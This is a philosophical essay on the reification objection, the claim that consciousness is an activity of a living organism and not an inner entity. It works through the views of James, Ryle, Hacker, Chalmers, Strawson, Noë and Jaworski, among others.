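# Is consciousness a thing or something an organism does? The reification objection in debates about the self

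## What does it mean to treat consciousness as a thing?

"Consciousness" is the ordinary word for being awake and aware, and for experiences such as a toothache, the noise of traffic or a thought about lunch. It has been near the centre of philosophical thinking about the mind since the seventeenth century. Most of the debate is about how a body could come to have consciousness, but a less noticed dispute is about what kind of item the noun names, if it names one at all. People talk as though consciousness were something inside a person that can be lost, receive messages, or watch while the rest of the body works. According to the reification objection, anyone who takes this talk literally has mistaken an activity of the whole living body for an entity inside it. The objection affects how people understand themselves, because someone who thinks of consciousness as an inner thing can easily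 come to think that they are that thing.

We say that a boxer who is knocked out "loses consciousness" and later "regains" it, and the grammar suggests that consciousness is a possession. But he can also lose his balance, and nobody thinks his balance is an object. The philosopher Hacker notes in *The Sad and Sorry History of Consciousness* that English speakers began to use "consciousness" for wakefulness, and to talk of losing and regaining it, only in the middle of the nineteenth century. When "conscious" entered the language at the beginning of the seventeenth century, it meant sharing knowledge with somebody else.

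A driver who says that a road sign "never reached consciousness" is treating consciousness as a place that some messages enter and others do not. In *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, Lakoff and Johnson (1980) describe how speakers project the status of an entity or a substance onto something that lacks it. One of their examples is the mind as a container, which a tune can get into and not leave. Scientists sometimes draw consciousness as a container too. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Block (1995) reproduces a model by the psychologist Daniel Schacter in which a box marked "phenomenal consciousness" stands between the mind's specialised modules (for faces, words and the like) and an executive system that controls reasoning and speech. Block uses the diagram to explain his own distinctions but does not endorse the box. He suggests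 that consciousness might instead be a feature of the whole brain.

The phrase "my brain decided, not me" commits what Mudrik and Maoz, in *Me & My Brain*, call the double-subject fallacy, which is treating the brain and the whole person as two subjects that can be in different psychological states and even interact. They find it in prominent neuroscientific texts, although few neuroscientists would openly defend dualism, the doctrine that mind and body are separate substances. *Does It Matter Whether You or Your Brain Did It?* (Maoz, Sita and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such wording changes how guilty people judge a wrongdoer to be. The first experiment found an effect, but a second with a different story (1,794 participants) and an exact replication of the first (1,810 participants) did not. The wording therefore seems not to mislead readers, at least about guilt.

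Phrases such as "losing consciousness" don't by themselves show that a speaker believes consciousness is a thing. Lakoff and Johnson point out that English speakers also talk of ideas as plants, money and food, and that these metaphors contradict one another, so someone who uses them all is unlikely to believe them all literally. The mistake, if there is one, begins when someone reasons from the metaphor, for example by asking where in the head consciousness is kept, or by concluding that it could exist without the body because a body can lose it.

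### Reification

To reify, from the Latin *res*, "thing", is to treat an activity, a capacity or an abstraction as if it were a thing in its own right. A smile, for example, is real, and people can see, time and photograph it, but it is not something separate from the face that smiles. When the face relaxes, the smile ends without going anywhere. Nouns make this easy to forget. In *Reification and Cognitive Science*, the psychologist Ianì (2024) gives the examples of "a walk" and "a journey", which make a series of actions sound like an object, and argues that psychologists have done the same with "the self".

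Philosophers say that a smile depends on something else for its existence. Koslicki (2018), in *Ontological Dependence*, lists it as a stock example, along with the holes in a piece of Emmentaler and lightning, which depends on its electrons. Lightning can still start fires, so showing that consciousness depends on a body would not show that it is unreal or that it does nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) mostly treats the noun "consciousness" as shorthand for whatever the adjective "conscious" attributes, so using it no more commits a speaker to an extra entity than using "square" commits him to squareness. It compares consciousness to life. Since biologists gave up vitalism, the theory that a special force animates living bodies, nobody counts life as an ingredient in addition to living things and what goes on in them. But the entry also describes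 an alternative, that consciousness could be like an electromagnetic field. Fields could also look like a mere way of summarising how particles behave, but physicists now regard them as constituents of the world in their own right. Much of the dispute depends on which comparison is better, and grammar cannot settle that.

### The terms of the dispute

Part of the trouble is that "conscious" has several meanings. A person or animal is conscious when it is awake and aware, which philosophers call creature consciousness. A patient coming round from an anaesthetic is regaining it. A particular perception, thought or wish can also be conscious, which is called state consciousness. A man who envies his brother without knowing it is awake, but his envy is not a conscious state. A knocked-out boxer loses creature consciousness, while an unnoticed road sign fails to produce state consciousness, so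 "consciousness" refers to different things in the two cases.

Block made another distinction standard, between two kinds of consciousness that a state can have. Phenomenal consciousness is experience as a person feels it. There is "something it is like", in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, to taste coffee or have a headache. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. In Block's example, two people are deep in conversation when, at noon, one of them realises that a deafening pneumatic drill has been digging up the street for some time. On Block's account, he was phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but access conscious of it only from noon, when he could remark on it or get up and shut the window. Block admits that the example rests on introspection. Someone who doubts it can say that the man's ears registered the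 drill without his experiencing anything, and that at noon he drew on that record. Still, the example shows that the two ideas differ, whether or not one kind of consciousness ever occurs without the other.

Block concedes that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity and can only point to it. Hacker thinks there is nothing to point to. He observes that a teenager asked what it was like to win at Wimbledon answers that it was overwhelming, not that it was *like* overwhelming, and he concludes that the supposed "something it is like" is a product of bad grammar. He also argues that most experiences have no special feel. Seeing the lamp posts on a walk down the street, for example, is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A defender of the term will reply that grey lamp posts look different from red ones even to somebody indifferent to both, so an experience can have a feel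 without being pleasant or unpleasant. That reply seems right as far as it goes, and the term is too widely used to avoid.

An unconscious process affects a person's perception, thought or action without being one of her experiences. For example, someone who has counted the vowels in a list of words may later recognise none of the words. But Block reports that if she is then asked to complete "rea-" in any way she likes, she is more likely to write "reason" if that word was on the list. Brain damage can cause stranger cases, such as blindsight, in which patients guess correctly about objects they say they cannot see.

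The remaining terms concern who or what is conscious. An organism is a living body whose parts work together to keep the whole going. A dog's heart, for example, pumps blood to the legs, which the dog uses to chase the food that keeps its heart beating. An agent is a being that acts for its own ends, as the dog does when it scratches at the door to be let out. Organisms are the familiar agents, and philosophers dispute whether there are others. A subject of experience is whatever has an experience. If the dog has a sore paw, the subject is whatever feels the soreness. Most people would say this is the dog, but some philosophers and scientists would say it is the dog's brain, or a stream of experiences that the brain produces. The definition allows all of these answers. The terms also don't all cover the same beings, since an oak is an organism but few people think it feels anything.

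### Three ways to separate consciousness

People who say that consciousness is separable from the rest of a person can mean quite different things by it:

1. The existence claim: consciousness could exist without the rest of the organism.
2. The explanation claim: a theory can explain consciousness apart from unconscious processes and apart from what consciousness does.
3. The identity claim: consciousness is what I am, and the rest of me is not.

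Descartes came close to holding all of these claims. He thought he was an immaterial thinking substance that could survive his body. He also thought it self-evident that nobody has a thought without being conscious of it, so he could not use unconscious thoughts to explain anything. But some of the claims could be true and others false, and many people hold one without the others.

The Australian philosopher Chalmers (1995) makes the best-known case for the explanation claim in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*. He argues that scientists can fully explain how a brain focuses attention, integrates information or reports on its own states by specifying a mechanism that does the job. This would still leave unexplained why any physical process comes with experience, so that there is something it is like to be the creature in which it goes on. Chalmers calls this the hard problem. Somebody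 who accepts that biologists have explained how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complains that they have not explained how it is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene". According to Chalmers, it is no such mistake to accept an explanation of how a brain discriminates and reports and still ask why anybody experiences anything.

Chalmers also rejects the comparison with life. Vitalists invented their vital force to explain what living things can do, and biologists could drop it once chemistry explained the same things. Experience is what a theory has to explain, not a hypothesis of that kind. This is a strong reply to anyone who would discard experience, but a weaker one to the reification objection, since a smile also has to be explained and is not an entity in its own right.

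None of this commits Chalmers to the existence claim, which requires consciousness without a body. He holds that experience depends on physical processes, and proposes treating it as a fundamental feature of the world, like mass or charge, with its own laws connecting it to the physical. He does hold that one can coherently conceive of any physical process occurring without experience, but that would be a body without consciousness, and readers often confuse the two ideas. Block denies that phenomenal consciousness is the same as any function, but allows that it may play a causal role, as the water does in a hydraulic computer.

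By contrast, the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which Chalmers discusses as a rival approach, treats consciousness as a matter of what information does and where it goes. On this theory, contents are conscious when they reach a central workspace, a kind of blackboard that many specialised unconscious processors can read. The explanation therefore depends on those processors. Chalmers objects that the theory explains only how contents become accessible.

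A woman who visits her father in the last stage of dementia and says that he is no longer there comes close to making the identity claim. She may still reject the existence claim, because she is sure that nothing of him will outlast his brain. John Locke, in the seventeenth century, made consciousness essential to being the same person over time but refused to guess what substance, if any, underlies it. One can also accept the existence claim and reject the identity claim. *St. Thomas Aquinas on Death and the Separated Soul* sets out a reading of Aquinas, which other scholars dispute, on which the soul goes on existing after death but is not the human person who died. Aquinas wrote that "my soul is not me". He was writing about the soul, so this is only a parallel, but by the same logic consciousness could survive a person without being that person.

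The reification objection is strongest against the existence claim, since an activity needs something to carry it out. By itself, it is weaker against the other two claims. A musicologist can analyse a tune without mentioning the singer's lungs, and a person could conceivably regard himself as an activity rather than a body.

### The main positions

On the entity view, consciousness is a constituent of the world in its own right, as an electromagnetic field is. William James attacked this view in 1904, and it has few defenders today. On the brain-process view, consciousness is something that goes on in the nervous system, and neuroscientists have to find out which process it is. The biologist Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch once proposed that it was nerve cells firing in step at 35 to 75 cycles a second. On the organism view, consciousness is an activity of the whole living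 creature in its surroundings, and looking for it inside the head is like looking for life inside an animal. The philosopher Noë argues in *Life Is the Way the Animal Is in the World* that life is the way the animal engages with its world. On the illusionist view, people have states that they can notice and report, but they are wrong to think these states also have the felt quality that makes the hard problem look hard.

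## Why did James, Ryle and Hacker deny that consciousness is an entity?

When the American philosopher and psychologist William James attacked the view that consciousness is an entity, its defenders attributed very little to that entity. Philosophers had once believed in souls, which could act and suffer and had a destiny after death. *Does 'Consciousness' Exist?* (James, 1904) describes how followers of Immanuel Kant reduced the soul to a mere witness, which they called consciousness. Nothing could happen to this witness, and it did nothing except be present while things happened. Even a person's self and efforts of will were only things it witnessed. James thought philosophers should give up an entity they could say so little about, and he had been telling his students so for seven or eight years.

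### Consciousness as a function

James knew that his answer would sound absurd, since thoughts plainly exist. He denied only that the word "consciousness" stands for an entity. He said it stands for a function, that of knowing. Philosophers had brought in consciousness, as a special stuff or quality of being, to explain how some things not only exist but are also known, and James thought he could explain this without any such stuff.

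Many of James's opponents held that an experience has two ingredients. When someone sees blue, one ingredient is the blue and the other is her consciousness of it. James quotes G. E. Moore, who admitted that the consciousness seems to vanish when we look for it, as if it were transparent, but insisted that we can make it out if we look attentively enough. James compares the two ingredients to the oil and pigment in paint. If the paint stands long enough, the pigment sinks and leaves clear oil on top. His opponents thought that careful introspection could separate consciousness from its content in a similar way, at least far enough to tell that they are distinct.

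James used the same example of paint to make the opposite point. All of the paint is merchandise when it is in a pot in the shop, and all of it is part of a picture when it is on a canvas with other paints around it. The paint needs no added pictorial ingredient, because the difference lies in its surroundings. In the same way, James says, an undivided piece of experience counts as a thought in one set of surroundings and as a thing in another.

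James's main example is the room in which the reader is sitting. It seems to be in two places, out in space and in the reader's mind, and philosophers had long puzzled over how one room could be in both. James answers that a single point can lie on two lines if the lines cross there. One line is the reader's biography, including what she felt and decided before she looked up and what she does next. The other is the history of the house, including its carpentry, papering and heating. As part of the house, the room has stood for thirty years, and it would take an earthquake or a gang of men to destroy it. As part of her biography, it may have begun a moment ago, and she can end it by closing her eyes. So when she says "the room is in my consciousness," she is describing how the room is connected to the rest of her life, not placing it inside a container.

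An obvious objection is that fire is hot and the thought of fire is not, so if they are the same piece of experience, it seems to have contradictory properties. James replies that we sort experiences by what they do to one another. Some fires always burn sticks and warm our bodies. Others burn a stick or leave it green, just as we please, and we call these mental. Similarly, an imagined knife can be sharp without cutting real wood. This is a good account of how people tell imagination from reality, but it suits rooms and knives better than headaches. A room belongs to the history of a house as well as to the biography of the person who sees it. A headache belongs to the sufferer's biography, and although James says that pains hover between inner and outer, it is hard to see what other history a headache would belong to.

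The last objection James answered was that we simply feel our thinking flowing inside us, in contrast to the objects we think about. He replied that his own stream of thinking, when he examined it, consisted chiefly of his breathing. Kant had said that an "I think" must be able to accompany all my ideas, and James said that what actually accompanies them is "I breathe". He believed that philosophers had built the entity they call consciousness out of this sensation and small muscular adjustments in the head, and he pointed out that "spirit" originally meant breath. This is the weakest part of the essay, because people can hold their breath for half a minute and go on thinking. James could answer that he was explaining what people notice when they think they are noticing consciousness, and that a person holding his breath notices plenty of strain. But his evidence was his own introspection,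 and he said that he spoke only for himself.

People who think of consciousness as something an organism does often count James as an ally, but he only partly agrees with them. Functions usually need something to perform them, as pumping needs a heart. James, however, thought that knowing needs no knower except the passing thought, and that knowing is a relation between pieces of what he called "pure experience". *Introduction to William James* reprints a 1905 summary in which he denies that consciousness, as people commonly understand it, exists "any more than does Matter". In his view, experience comes first, and living bodies are among the things we sort out of it. Somebody can therefore agree with James that consciousness is not an entity and still reject the view that it is something an organism does.

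### A category mistake

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle started from what ordinary people say about each other. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked what he called the dogma of the ghost in the machine. According to this doctrine, which he traced mainly to Descartes, everybody lives through two histories, the public history of a body in space and the private history of a mind that is not in space and that only its owner can observe.

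Ryle asks the reader to imagine a foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge for the first time. His hosts show him the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and he then asks where the University is. They have to explain that the University is the way in which these institutions are organised, not another institution alongside them. The visitor has made a category mistake, which is to treat something as belonging to one logical type when it belongs to another. Ryle thinks that someone who has seen a person talking, calculating, joking and losing her temper, and who then asks about the mind behind all this, is making the same mistake.

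One way to detect a mistake of this kind is to check whether two items belong on the same list. A shopper can say that she bought a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but it would be silly to add that she also bought a pair of gloves. Ryle thinks it is just as silly to say that there are bodies and there are also minds, or that some causes of our movements are physical and others mental. He finds neither half of such a sentence absurd by itself, and he says that doing long division and making a joke are both mental processes.

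Ryle also explains how Descartes came to make the mistake. Galileo had shown that mechanics could cover everything in space. Descartes accepted this as a scientist, but as a religious man he could not accept that human nature was only a more complicated sort of clockwork. He saw that words like "clever" and "intend" do not describe mechanical processes, and he concluded that they must describe non-mechanical ones. He therefore treated the mind as a second engine inside the body, but he could describe it only in negative terms, as something that was not in space, did not move and could not be observed by anyone else.

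Consciousness had a special job in this doctrine. Since nobody can see a non-spatial mind with his eyes, its owner needed another way of finding out what went on there. According to Ryle, philosophers modelled this on light. They supposed that mental events glow, like phosphorescent sea water, and so reveal themselves to the mind in which they occur. Ryle calls this "para-optics" and makes several objections to it:

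- If you ask a man whether he really smells something, he never replies that he must do, because he is vividly conscious of smelling it. On the theory, that ought to be his best evidence.
- People make mistakes about their own states of mind. They deny in good faith that they are irritated, and they are surprised to notice a clock stop when they had not, as they think, been aware of its ticking.
- If I am conscious of drawing a conclusion, it makes sense to ask whether I am also conscious of being conscious of it. If the answer is always yes, the series never ends. If at some point it is no, then something mental is not conscious, and consciousness cannot be what defines the mental.

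Ryle replaces the inner light with an ability. People can usually say what they have just been doing, hearing or imagining, and this doesn't require a private stage. The objections work against the idea of a light that never misleads, and the last one works against anyone who includes consciousness in the definition of the mental. But a defender of private experience doesn't have to hold either view, and can say that an irritated man feels something and misdescribes it.

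Ryle's comparison with the University proves less than he wanted. Universities exist, own land and sign contracts, and some have outlasted all their original buildings and members. The visitor was wrong to expect another item of the same sort as the colleges, but he would have been right to think the University real. So the comparison shows at most that a mind is not a further part of a person, on a level with her limbs and organs.

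Nothing about the University remains hidden from a visitor who has seen all its parts and understood how they work together, but some of a person's mental life can remain hidden from observers. Ryle says that Boswell described Samuel Johnson's mind when he described how Johnson wrote, talked, ate and fidgeted. But he admits that the description was incomplete, because Johnson kept some thoughts to himself and had dreams and daydreams that only he could have recorded. Ryle regarded these episodes as a small corner of a person's mental life, but they are usually what people have in mind when they believe that consciousness is something more than behaviour. Julia Tanney defends most of Ryle's book in her commentary, but notes that Ryle himself came to think he had played such episodes down too much.

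### An inner sense

Hacker argues that people managed without the idea of consciousness as an inner faculty until Descartes and his successors invented it. The ancient Greeks and Romans had no word for consciousness. The nearest verbs, *sunoida* and *conscio*, meant to know something together with somebody else, or simply to know it well. Aristotle's followers thought of the mind as a set of powers, such as reasoning and willing, and thought we learn about these powers by watching people use them. But Hacker thinks the later confusion grew out of the ancients' view that we know we are seeing or hearing by a common or internal sense.

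Descartes used the word "conscious" just once in his *Meditations* (1641), in a passage about whether he has the power to keep himself in existence. He worked out his view of consciousness in replying to critics of that remark, but never quite settled whether being conscious of a thought is a second thought about the first or the same thing as thinking it. Almost fifty years later, Locke gave the idea the form in which it spread. He defined consciousness as "the perception of what passes in a Man's own Mind", which made it a kind of sense that perceives a person's own mental operations. Hacker points out that this would be an odd sense, because it has no organ, works equally well in all conditions and never fails.

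The history shows that a sensible account of human beings need not start from consciousness, and that the inner sense was a theory that somebody had to propose. It doesn't refute anything by itself, since the Greeks also had no word for oxygen, which existed anyway. Hacker then argues that the theory is false, and his argument focuses on one step that he thinks almost everybody takes without noticing.

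Hacker denies that a woman in severe pain knows with certainty that she is in pain, even though she can neither doubt it nor be mistaken about it. It makes sense to speak of certainty when we cannot doubt something because the evidence has ruled out every alternative, but sometimes doubt makes no sense to begin with. If a man walking through a wood touched each great oak and said he doubted whether it was a tree, we would think him deranged rather than give him more evidence. Hacker thinks the woman's pain is the same kind of case. Since she could not be in doubt, there is no doubt for certainty to exclude, and since she could not be ignorant of the pain, nothing counts as her knowing about it either. She is able to say that it hurts, but if we insist that she also knows it, we will want to be told how she knows, and an inner sense is the natural answer.

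Many philosophers will not fully agree with Hacker. A man at a party who announced that he knew his own name would sound odd because this is too obvious to mention, but he would still know it. "I know I am in pain" may be odd for the same reason. Even so, Hacker is right that if someone cannot be wrong about being in pain, it does not follow that she found it out by looking inside herself.

### The argument from grammar

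James attacked a stuff, Ryle a private stage and Hacker an inner sense, and they would have disagreed about much else. But a common line of argument runs through their work, and many later writers have relied on it:

1. "Consciousness" is a noun that speakers formed from the adjective "conscious", which they apply to people, to animals and to their states.
2. A noun of this kind can be useful without naming a thing. Nobody thinks that "punctuality" names one.
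3. People can describe everything they use the word "consciousness" for by mentioning activities, abilities and relations, such as waking up, noticing, feeling and being able to report.
4. Nobody should believe in an additional entity that explains nothing further.
5. So nobody has a reason to believe that consciousness is an entity.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but they show only that we can't infer that consciousness is a thing from the fact that there is a noun for it. It doesn't follow that there is no such thing, because nouns are a poor guide either way. Eighteenth-century chemists thought "heat" named a fluid that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones, and they were wrong. "Contagion" at first meant only touching, but bacteriologists later found that when a disease spreads by contact, something does pass from one person to the other.

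The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which a serious opponent denies. Chalmers's hard problem, for example, is about what remains once scientists have explained every function, and doesn't rely on the noun "consciousness". He would count James's knowing and Ryle's log-keeping as functions. To answer him, a critic has to show that nothing remains, and can't do that by appealing to grammar. Hacker's complaint about the phrase "something it is like" doesn't help either, since a patient who describes her pain in bad English still has the pain.

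The fourth premise is a fair demand, and it challenges the entity view. Physicists have better grounds for believing in electromagnetic fields than the word "field". A radio signal carries energy, and that energy has to be somewhere between leaving the transmitter and reaching the receiver. Anyone who thinks that consciousness is an ingredient of the world in the same sense needs a comparable fact, one that makes sense if consciousness is a thing in its own right but not if it is an activity. The existence of experience is not such a fact, since activities exist too.

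### Replies from realists

The philosopher Galen Strawson is a forceful critic of those who explain consciousness away. In *A hundred years of consciousness*, Strawson (2019) argues that anyone who has ever felt pain, hunger or dismay knows what conscious experience is, because to have it is to know it. He denies that it might be an illusion, because truly seeming to feel pain is feeling pain, even if a hypnotist causes it without any injury. He also rejects philosophical behaviourism, the view that consciousness is nothing more than behaviour and tendencies to behave, and compares it to the theory that consciousness is really pizza. Pizza exists, so in a sense consciousness would exist if that theory were true, but everyone knows from their own case that consciousness isn't pizza. Strawson admits that this argument begs the question, but thinks one has to do so when a theory is crazy enough.

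Strawson's argument does not answer the reification objection, because nothing in it supports an entity over and above the living brain. He says himself that James did not deny the existence of experience, "rather the contrary". It is less clear whether Ryle is a target, since readers have usually taken him for a behaviourist but Tanney argues that he wasn't one. Hacker would dispute the premise that having an experience is knowing it, for the reasons he gives about pain. But even if Hacker is wrong and people know their own pains with certainty, knowing that something is going on is different from knowing what sort of thing it is. A man can be sure that it is light outside without knowing whether light is a substance, a wave or a stream of particles. Strawson says that we know exactly what consciousness is, but he means that we know how it feels. He allows that we do not know all that is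 going on in us when an experience occurs, and he takes experiences to be complicated neural processes.

Daniel Dennett, the American philosopher whom Strawson named as one of the chief deniers, made a similar distinction in reply. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that of course consciousness exists, and that it "just isn't what most people think it is". Strawson counts this as changing the meaning of the word. They disagree about whether being sure that we have experiences also makes us authorities on their nature, and on that point Dennett has the stronger case. His view is harder to defend for pain, because it is difficult to say what would be left of pain without the way it feels.

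The American philosopher John Searle made a different objection, about method, to Hacker and the neuroscientist Max Bennett. They hold that it makes sense to say that a living person thinks or feels, but not that her brain does, because we learn to use words like "pain" from how people behave. According to *Do Brains Think?*, Searle took them to be confusing pain with the signs by which we recognise it. A doctor may tell from a patient's groans that the patient is in pain, but the groans are not the pain, and how the doctor can tell doesn't settle what pain is or where it occurs. If Searle is right, our everyday rules for using a word don't limit what scientists may discover about the thing it refers to.

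Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, answer that they were not competing with scientists, because they had offered no theory of how the brain works and wanted only to clarify the concepts neuroscientists use to build such theories. This defence needs a fairly clean line between conceptual and factual questions, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that there is no such line. The word "atom" illustrates his point. It originally meant something that nobody could cut, but when physicists split the atom, they dropped the old meaning and kept the word instead of treating talk of a split atom as nonsense.

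A defender of Hacker can accept that physicists were free to change the meaning of "atom", but point out that they could then no longer argue that atoms last for ever on the grounds that nothing can divide them. Likewise, a neuroscientist can use "consciousness" as a name for some process in the brain, but she cannot then claim that finding this process locates the inner witness, or the thing that a person really is, because those ideas came with the older use of the word.

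## If consciousness is not a thing, what is it?

Philosophers usually contrast objects, such as stones and chairs, with events, such as weddings and explosions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) explains that objects exist while events happen, and that an object is wholly present at every moment it exists while an event has earlier and later parts. So someone who denies that consciousness is a thing still has to say which of several other kinds of item it is. James called it a function, which doesn't settle the question.

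Suppose that a woman listens to a three-minute tune on the radio. Her consciousness of the tune could belong to any of six kinds:

| Her consciousness of the tune is | How it lasts | How we count it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a state | It holds, complete, at every moment from the first note to the last | We say that she is in it, and rarely count it | Someone who is in it |
| an event | It takes three minutes and has a first half and a second half | Hearing the tune today and again tomorrow makes two | Someone it happens to |
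| a process | It goes on, and any stretch of it is more of the same | We measure it in minutes, as we measure water in litres | Something in which it goes on |
| an activity | It goes on for as long as she keeps it up | We measure it in minutes | Someone who does it |
| a capacity | She has it even when the radio is off | We count the kinds, such as hearing and sight | Someone who has it, whether or not she uses it |
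| a manner | It lasts as long as the hearing does | There is nothing to count, as with the slowness of a walk | An act of hearing, and so a hearer |

Writers often use "process" and "activity" interchangeably, but the difference matters here. Rusting is a process, and nobody does it. Knitting is an activity.

The British philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy held that no experience is a state, although philosophers often speak of "conscious states". *Occurrent States* (Steward 2018) explains his reason. You can know that 9 and 5 make 14 for years without anything happening. But hearing has to keep going, even if the radio plays a single unchanging note, and each second of it is a new occurrence.

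Matthew Soteriou, the philosopher whose work Steward is discussing, adds that someone staring at an object can see it suddenly vanish, though there is no instant at which she sees it both there and gone. Similarly, she can hear a tune, though only a note or chord is sounding at any instant. If her consciousness were merely a state that she is in at each instant, it would be hard to explain how she sees the object vanish or hears the tune.

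If we ask someone hearing a clarinet what the experience is like, she will describe herself, for example by saying that it seems to her that a clarinet is playing. Soteriou concludes that we need both states and happenings. The listener is in the state of hearing a clarinet because something is happening, and we can say what is happening only by saying how things seem to her. Steward accepts this but rejects his further claim that some states must themselves be happenings, since she thinks a state by definition holds and does not occur.

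Consciousness is unlikely to be a capacity, since a woman in dreamless sleep keeps her capacity to hear when she is not conscious. Hanna writes in *Consciousness is a Form of Life* that you, I and the person next door all have a capacity for consciousness. On this account, consciousness must be what the capacity is for.

A more promising view is that consciousness is a manner of doing something. Some philosophers hold that a mental act is conscious when the person has a second mental act directed at it. Thomasson replies in *After Brentano* that there is only one act. We see, hear and think consciously, and this no more requires a second act than believing something strongly requires a second belief. On her view, a person does these things consciously when things seem a certain way to them. This account needs no inner observer, but it fits some feelings badly. A slow walk would still be a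 walk without the slowness, and a patient with blindsight sees in some sense, though not consciously. But if we take the feeling away from a vague gloom, it is hard to say what is left for "consciously" to describe.

The woman's being awake is plausibly a state, her listening a process while it lasts, and her hearing the whole tune an event, so no single category has to fit every use of the word "consciousness". But McGinn, in *Ontology of Mind*, doubts that any of these categories fits the mind, because we got our basic categories from evolution and perception, which never had to represent the mind's structure accurately. If he is right, we can still deny that consciousness is a thing, but we can't yet say what it is instead.

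### The analogy with life

Noë says that consciousness is something we do. He compares it to life, a process that an animal takes part in together with its surroundings, not an extra item among its organs. Not every biologist has accepted this about life. The embryologist Hans Driesch, who died in 1941, explained life by an "entelechy", which Bechtel and Richardson (1998), in *Vitalism*, describe as a substantial entity that controls organic processes. Noë also compares consciousness to dancing. A lot has to happen inside a dancer, but she is responding to the music and her partner, and Noë thinks it would be crazy to say that the dance is inside her.

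Some of Noë's evidence comes from goggles that swap left and right. People who put them on report edges that break up, objects that bulge and seemingly random movement, rather than a neatly reversed room. They see things as they are only after wearing the goggles for a long time. Noë argues that the goggles upset what people expect to see when they move, so seeing must involve a practical grasp of how movement changes what we see.

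The effect of the goggles is good evidence that seeing is a skill, but a brain could store the expectations that they upset. Digestion is something an animal does, yet it happens in the gut. So the analogy with life supports the claim that consciousness is not an object, but it doesn't show that consciousness extends beyond the head.

### Jaworski's argument

Chalmers objected to the comparison with life, arguing that experience, unlike the vital force, is not a theorist's invention. William Jaworski replies in *Hylomorphism and the Construct of Consciousness* that Chalmers's notion of experience also depends on a theory.

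Hylomorphism (from the Greek for "matter" and "form") goes back to Aristotle and is the view that living things are matter organised by characteristic activities. Socrates gains and loses material throughout his life, yet he holds together. If a further entity held him together, we would have to ask what joined that entity to the rest of him, and the same question would arise about whatever did the joining. Jaworski concludes that holding himself together is something Socrates does.

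Socrates also coordinates his parts when he throws a ball, and the throw consists of this coordination as well as the movements of his muscles. Jaworski thinks that perceiving is a coordinated activity too. The woman's hearing of the tune would then involve her power to hear it and its power to be heard, the workings of her ears and brain, and the way in which all this is coordinated. His argument runs roughly as follows:

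1. If hylomorphism is true, an experience is a coordinated activity of a living thing.
2. A description of the powers, the parts and their coordination covers everything about such an activity, including how it feels.
3. So if hylomorphism is true, there is no hard problem.
4. So anyone who insists that there is a hard problem is assuming that hylomorphism is false.

The last step needs more support. A traveller who reports a black swan contradicts the theory that all swans are white without assuming that the theory is false. Chalmers can say that he is likewise reporting that a complete description of the activity would not explain why it is felt. Jaworski could answer that we don't observe a gap in an explanation the way we observe a swan, and that vitalists were just as sure that chemistry could not fully explain life. So how much weight Chalmers's report deserves depends on whether we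 trust this kind of conviction.

The second premise is also open to doubt. Someone could accept Jaworski's account of how Socrates holds together and throws a ball, but deny that the same sort of description covers everything about hearing a tune. Jaworski is right that the hard problem conflicts with his theory, but he hasn't shown that the theory is true.

### Dance, rain and fire

If consciousness is an activity like dancing, it seems to follow that it cannot exist apart from the organism, since there can be no dance without a dancer. But dancing is only one example of an activity, and other examples suggest the opposite.

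In "it is raining", "it" doesn't refer to anybody who does the raining. Rain does need drops of water, and *An Ontology for Event Semantics*, a 1995 dissertation, argues that events, processes and states can exist only if their participants do. But the drops don't perform the rain as a dancer performs a dance. The drops also come and go, so a shower can move from one valley to the next and arrive with none of its original drops.

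More than two thousand years ago, Buddhists used fire to think about consciousness. In *The Greater Craving-Destruction Discourse*, a monk called Sāti claims that the same consciousness wanders from birth to birth. The Buddha rebukes him and says that consciousness arises only in dependence on conditions. Just as we call a fire a wood fire or a grass fire according to what it burns, we call consciousness that depends on the ear and sounds ear-consciousness. According to a note to *Sutta 38*, another version of the same text, the traditional commentary takes this to mean that a log fire goes out when the logs are finished and does not move on to the kindling. But in a different discourse, somebody asks the Buddha what sustains a flame when the wind carries it a long way, and he answers that the wind does. So a fire always needs something to sustain it, but that can change, as when a fire spreads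 from a log to a curtain and goes on burning after the log has turned to ash.

If consciousness is like a fire, it cannot exist on its own, but it could conceivably pass from one body to another. This would be possible even if consciousness is like dancing, since a reel can continue while its dancers are replaced one by one.

The German physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg wrote in the eighteenth century that Descartes was not entitled to "I think". He recommended saying *es denkt*, "it thinks", as Germans say *es blitzt* when there is lightning (notebook entry quoted in Mengaldo 2017). Many readers have taken him to mean that there could be thoughts without a thinker. The usual reply, which McGinn's *The Cogito* traces to the logician Gottlob Frege, is that a thought has to be somebody's. McGinn sympathizes with the reply but points out that it proves only that someone exists, while Descartes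 concluded that he himself did. Even if every thought needs a thinker, the thinker might be an organism, a brain or a soul.

Hennig, in *Lichtenberg's Point*, instead takes the remark to mean that we are often the passive subjects of our thoughts, not that thoughts have no subject. We seem to be passive subjects of many experiences too. If the tune sticks in the woman's head all afternoon, she is not doing anything, and may want it to stop, but she is the one who has it. In *The Mind's Construction*, her review of Soteriou's book, Steward (2016) says that experiences by their nature happen to us. So an experience may need a subject without being something the subject does, and Noë's "something we do" is too narrow.

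To get from "consciousness is not a thing" to "consciousness is inseparable from the organism", we therefore need a further premise:

> Every experience belongs to a particular organism, as something that the organism does or undergoes, and could not go on without that organism.

If an experience must belong to an organism, the comparison with rain fails, and if it could not go on without that organism, the comparison with fire fails too. The premise that experiences meet both conditions may be true, but people who think the bearer of an experience is a brain or a stream of experiences will deny it, and pointing out that "consciousness" refers to an activity does not establish it.

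### Why is the activity felt?

While the woman listens to the tune, her stomach is digesting lunch and her immune system may be fighting a cold. These are also activities of a living body, but she doesn't feel them. So we cannot explain why listening is felt by saying that it is an activity. This is the hard problem again, and Chalmers can fairly say that treating consciousness as an activity rather than a thing has done nothing to solve it.

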